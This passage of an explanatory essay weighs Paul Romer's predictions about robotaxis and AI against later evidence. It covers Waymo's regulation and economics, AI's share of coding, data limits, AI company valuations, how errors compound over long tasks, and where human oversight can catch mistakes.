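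The most recent setback involved no injuries. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. This was the second such restriction of the year, and the first round of fixes hadn't solved the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. California imposed the restriction despite Waymo's good crash statistics, which supports Romer's point that averages aren't decisive. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, and it can return to California's freeways if it shows that its cars handle these situations safely. Sataua quotes Reimer as saying that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand.

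Polls suggest that most Americans are wary of self-driving cars and that familiarity makes people less so. In a survey by the motoring association AAA in early 2025, 61% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in one. Only 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year before. In San Francisco, where people see robotaxis every day, polls by GrowSF, an advocacy group friendly to the technology industry, found support rising from 44% in 2023 to 67% in July 2025. The research firm J.D. Power has found much more confidence among people who have ridden in a robotaxi than among the general public. Some of that gap must come from nervous people choosing not to ride, but this can't explain the rise in San Francisco, because GrowSF polled voters in general.

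States and cities have differed in how far they accept driverless cars. San Francisco's and San Jose's airports have let Waymo in. A 2025 Texas law requires operators of driverless cars to get state authorization but lets them expand freely once they have it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. Boston's city council has considered requiring a person in every self-driving car.

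Much of this opposition has little to do with deaths. At the San Francisco hearing on the power cut, nearly all the public comment came from union members worried about drivers' jobs. The supervisors complained about blocked streets and about the city's lack of power to regulate Waymo, which the state regulates instead. Romer may be right that politics will limit robotaxis, but for reasons he didn't give.

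### Whether there is money in it

Romer asked his hosts whether there was "money to be made investing in autonomous vehicles". Waymo's investors have made money, at least on paper. They valued the company at more than $45 billion in October 2024 and at $126 billion in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion.

Alphabet, which owns most of Waymo, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller ventures, under the name Other Bets. In 2025 the group lost about $7.5 billion on revenue of about $1.5 billion. The loss included a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' compensation. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Waymo's own revenue was running at more than $350 million a year.

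It is probably higher now. The price-comparison company Obi found that Waymo rides in San Francisco averaged about $20 in spring 2025. At that price, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year, or about $144,000 for each of 3,600 cars. Waymo doesn't publish what a car costs, but in 2021 its then chief executive compared the cost to that of a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests well over $100,000. Fares on that scale could pay for a car fairly quickly if it cost little to run.

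Remote helpers are a small part of the running costs. Seventy people on duty around the clock at $25 an hour (a guess, and probably too high for the Philippines) would cost about $15 million a year. Spread over the 400,000 weekly rides that Waymo was giving in February, that is about 75 cents a ride. So even if Romer is right that the job will always need people, they won't necessarily make the service unprofitable. Empty driving is a bigger problem. Hubbard reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so the fare for each passenger mile has to cover almost two miles of driving. Waymo also has to pay for depots, charging, cleaning, repairs and a large engineering staff.

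Chinese operators have much cheaper cars but also charge lower fares. Baidu says its RT6 robotaxi costs less than $30,000. Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, reported a net loss of $61.6 million for the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $25.4 million, of which only $6.7 million came from robotaxis. It also said its newest cars in Guangzhou were covering their own costs, with about 23 rides a day each. That calculation leaves out the cost of developing the software. By the end of 2025, no large operator had reported a profit on its robotaxi business as a whole.

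Romer's own economics explains why such losses needn't be permanent. Driving software is nonrival, like the tractor design, so its development cost can be spread over any number of cars. A company that loses billions while it is small can therefore become profitable as it grows, provided that each additional car earns more than it costs to buy and run. General Motors decided not to wait to see whether that would happen. Pony.ai says its cars in one city now meet that condition, while Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell whether its cars do.

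## Whether the lesson carries over to AI in general

Romer expected people to go on correcting AI much as he corrected Whisper's transcripts, and thought this was "still going to be a lot of the experience". Ransbotham compared this to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner keeps halving the distance to the finish and never arrives. If AI approaches full automation in that way, people will always have some work left to do.

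Romer contrasted this with a kind of technology he admired. In MIT Sloan Management Review's transcript, he describes an interface that shows a person data from many sensors, with software that turns the person's response into action. He believed such tools were already making the tank obsolete. He also had hopes for AI in teaching, and said the language-learning company Duolingo had "kind of delivered". He thought that people who built AI to make a person more capable would do well, but that those who built it to replace a person would be disappointed.

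This contrast isn't sharp, because the same tool can help one worker and replace another. Whisper made Romer more productive, but it also did nearly all the work of the typist who might otherwise have transcribed his recordings. Similarly, a remote helper who covers dozens of robotaxis gets more done, but those cars no longer have drivers. We therefore can't tell how many people a job still needs just by finding a person in the loop.

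### His predictions about software, data and a bubble

Later evidence contradicts Romer's view that AI could not write software. According to Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering*, the best models solved about a third of the problems in a standard coding test in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later. In October 2024, five months after the podcast, AI was writing 25% of Google's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the share rose to 50% by fall 2025 and later to 75%, with human developers reviewing the results.

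Romer's prediction that people would still be needed has held up better. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report behind that story, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research while "humans remain involved".

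By these figures, people are more involved in software development than in driving Waymo's cars. Waymo's remote helpers can give a car their attention for at most about 4% of its driving time. The two percentages measure different things, and a code change may count toward the 88% even if the person contributed very little. Still, Romer's argument suggests the reverse, since driving was his example of a job that machines couldn't take over. The explanation is probably economic. A robotaxi with an employee in it saves no wages, so Waymo had to remove the driver to have a business, while a coding tool is worth paying for even if a person has to guide it constantly.

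His second prediction was that "we're not going to have enough data". He told Bloomberg that developers had improved their models with more computing power and more data, and that more computing power was easy to get. His worry about data was reasonable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

However, models can also learn from their own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed how much this could improve a model's reasoning, and that letting the model use more computation on each answer also helped. Other companies soon did the same. A shortage of human text matters less when a computer can produce new problems and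 check the answers.

Progress since then has not slowed in the way he feared, at least on tasks a computer can grade. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, all of these figures are above 1, and a slowdown would have produced one below it. A shortage of data could still hold AI back in work that only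 people can judge, which METR's estimate mostly doesn't cover.

The third prediction had a deadline. In two years, Romer said, people would probably look back and say that "it really was a bubble". The two years ended in May 2026, and investors were then paying far more for AI companies than when he spoke:

- **Market values:** Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was worth about $2.8 trillion at the time of the interview and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024 and $380 billion in February 2026.
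- **Revenue:** Anthropic said that February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so investors were paying about 27 times annual revenue.
- **Investment:** Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned early in 2026 to spend roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers.

Prices have risen further since. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17% that day even though the wider market was falling. That left the company worth about $1.75 trillion, based on figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

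Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) reports that many investors fear a bubble, and they may be right. But a crash now would mainly show that people overpaid in 2026. Anthropic would have to lose about 99% of its present value before its May 2024 price looked too high. High prices are also poor evidence that AI will do what its backers expect, since investors once valued Cruise at about $30 billion.

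### Where AI still resembles the self-driving car

Romer's more durable point is that a system can look finished long before anyone can let it run unsupervised. Even a low error rate can ruin a long task.

If a model gets a question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of getting five such questions right in a row. Errors compound in the same way over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 97% chance of going well and one mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds only 54% of the time. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to go well 99.95% of the time. Karpathy described the same problem with his "nines".

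AI systems still fail at many of the longer tasks that their developers give them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers at the company complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

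People at OpenAI are still in the loop "just to get the job done", as Romer expected. However, the agents are improving fast. In March they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

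The company's researchers also show why strengthening people and replacing them are hard to separate. AI agents make people more powerful, as Romer recommended, but in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

### A proof and a left turn

Mistakes in driving are unusually serious. For many other tasks, people can check an AI system's work before using it, ask it to try again, or undo the result, so the system doesn't have to be as reliable.

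Suppose an AI system finds a correct proof of some theorem in only 1% of its attempts. It writes each attempt in a formal language, so a computer can check every step, and discards the ones that fail. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The failures used some computing time. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof, though a person still has to make sure the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

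A car turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow has to judge whether the gap is long enough, and it gets one attempt. If it gets this right 99.9% of the time, its chance of making 1,000 such turns without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The system that writes proofs needs only one success among many attempts, while the car has to succeed every time, so the car can fall short even though 99.9% sounds much better than the other system's success rate. Waymo's software checks a planned path before the car follows it, but that check relies on a forecast of what other drivers will do.

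Most work falls somewhere between these two:

| Task | Checking before it takes effect | Trying again | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step | As often as needed | Easy |
| Change to software | Tests and human review catch many errors | Easy before release | Usually possible, but not if private data has leaked |
| Prescription for acne | A physician can approve it | Easy until the patient uses it | Often possible by stopping treatment |
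| Left turn in traffic | Only against a forecast | Impossible once the car is committed | Impossible after a crash |

Checking takes people's time, though. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, reports that after her team began working with AI agents, the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Whether an unreliable agent is worth using depends on how long the review takes. If an agent completes 46% of tasks that would take a person three hours, and the person reviews its work and redoes any failures from scratch, delegating saves time on average as long as each review takes less than 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes. At March's success rate of 23%, the limit was about 41 minutes. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore be useful if the reviewer notices the failures, whereas a robotaxi that failed half the time would be worthless.

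Mistakes do get through. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. The error undermined work that depended on it, which shows how mistakes can spread when AI produces results faster than people can read them. But OpenAI could correct the record within a day, and nobody was hurt.

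Software also spreads more easily than robotaxis. A company can offer a better model to all its customers at once, while Waymo has to buy cars, find depots and get permission to operate. Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped* points out that Waymo also relies on detailed local maps, so it has to spend money on a new area before earning any there. These differences make driving a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt other kinds of AI, although easy distribution doesn't make a model reliable.

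### AI work that is closer to driving

Some uses of AI have the same problem as driving. Karpathy argued in his interview with Patel that writing software that people depend on is one of them, because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions. He excluded casual programming, where bad code does little harm. An agent that can delete files, send payments or change a running system may also do damage before anyone checks its work.

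Companies can reduce that danger by putting a person at the step that is hard to reverse. The Rundown AI cites an account from Anthropic in which its model Claude found and fixed a fault in a data pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer was mainly supervising, which is not what Romer meant by a human in the loop. Such arrangements therefore support his view less than the 88% of code changes that need human help.

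Medicine is even closer to driving, and a cautious regulator could introduce AI there much as Waymo introduced its cars. For example, an AI system might be allowed to prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check only a sample. The short list would limit the system the way an operating area limits a robotaxi, and reducing the physician's role would be like removing the employee from behind the wheel.

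The arithmetic of proving safety is the same too. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious error, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 such patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. A trial with such a drug would need many more patients before physicians could reduce their oversight. Romer's warning carries over well here, because early success on easy prescriptions would be little evidence of safety on rare and dangerous ones.

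Romer's hosts disagreed about how far people would accept this. Khodabandeh said he would still want a real doctor, even though AI had outperformed radiologists in some studies. Ransbotham replied that Khodabandeh could say so because he lived in Los Angeles, near excellent hospitals. For someone who can't see a doctor, the choice may be between AI and no treatment. Few people face that kind of choice with robotaxis, since they can usually get a ride from a human driver.

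### Delay followed by arrival

When Romer spoke, self-driving cars looked like a failed technology. Waymo's growth since then suggests they were late. Before Waymo opened its freeway service, a Slow Boring article argued that driverless cars had gone from overhyped to underhyped because, after years of missed promises, people had stopped noticing that they could already ride in one. The article draws no lesson for AI, but if AI follows the same path, people's disappointment with it will not reliably predict how it develops.

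One forecast about coding has roughly followed this pattern. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At Google that fall, the share was about half. The forecast failed, but Google's share later rose to three-quarters.

Karpathy says that many of his intuitions about AI come from his five years at Tesla, and he expects agents to take about a decade to become good enough to work like employees. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, partly because safety concerns limit how fast people can adopt it where mistakes have serious consequences.

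Karpathy would object to saying that self-driving cars have arrived, though, because he doesn't think the work is finished. Even if he's right, AI can progress much faster in mathematics or programming than in driving. A car has to react within a fraction of a second using the computer it carries, while a model in a data center can spend minutes or hours on a problem. The failure to master driving, after so much money and so many miles, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that machines will soon match people at most things.

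Others doubt that the delay will carry over at all. Patel raised the usual objection with Karpathy, that self-driving took so long because its failures do so much harm. Karpathy answered that software failures can be just as bad, but accepted that digital work is far easier to change than anything in the physical world. Neither Romer nor his hosts mentioned on the podcast that robotaxis help engineers build better robotaxis only by collecting data, whereas AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. METR thought this help from AI probably caused most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

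The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Its October report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building better AI a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If that help keeps growing, the delays in AI could be much shorter than those in self-driving. However, people still direct the research at all these labs. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

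The change that people predict also doesn't always arrive, even late. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. The software has improved greatly, but hospitals still want radiologists, whose job includes much more than reading scans.

Romer's warning was partly about betting on early progress, and the later success of self-driving cars doesn't refute that part. General Motors, Uber and Apple all gave up on their projects, while Waymo kept going because Alphabet could afford years of losses. An investor in 2017 who believed that driverless taxis would come was right, but could still have lost everything by choosing the wrong company or running out of money first. The same could happen to investors in AI, however capable it becomes.
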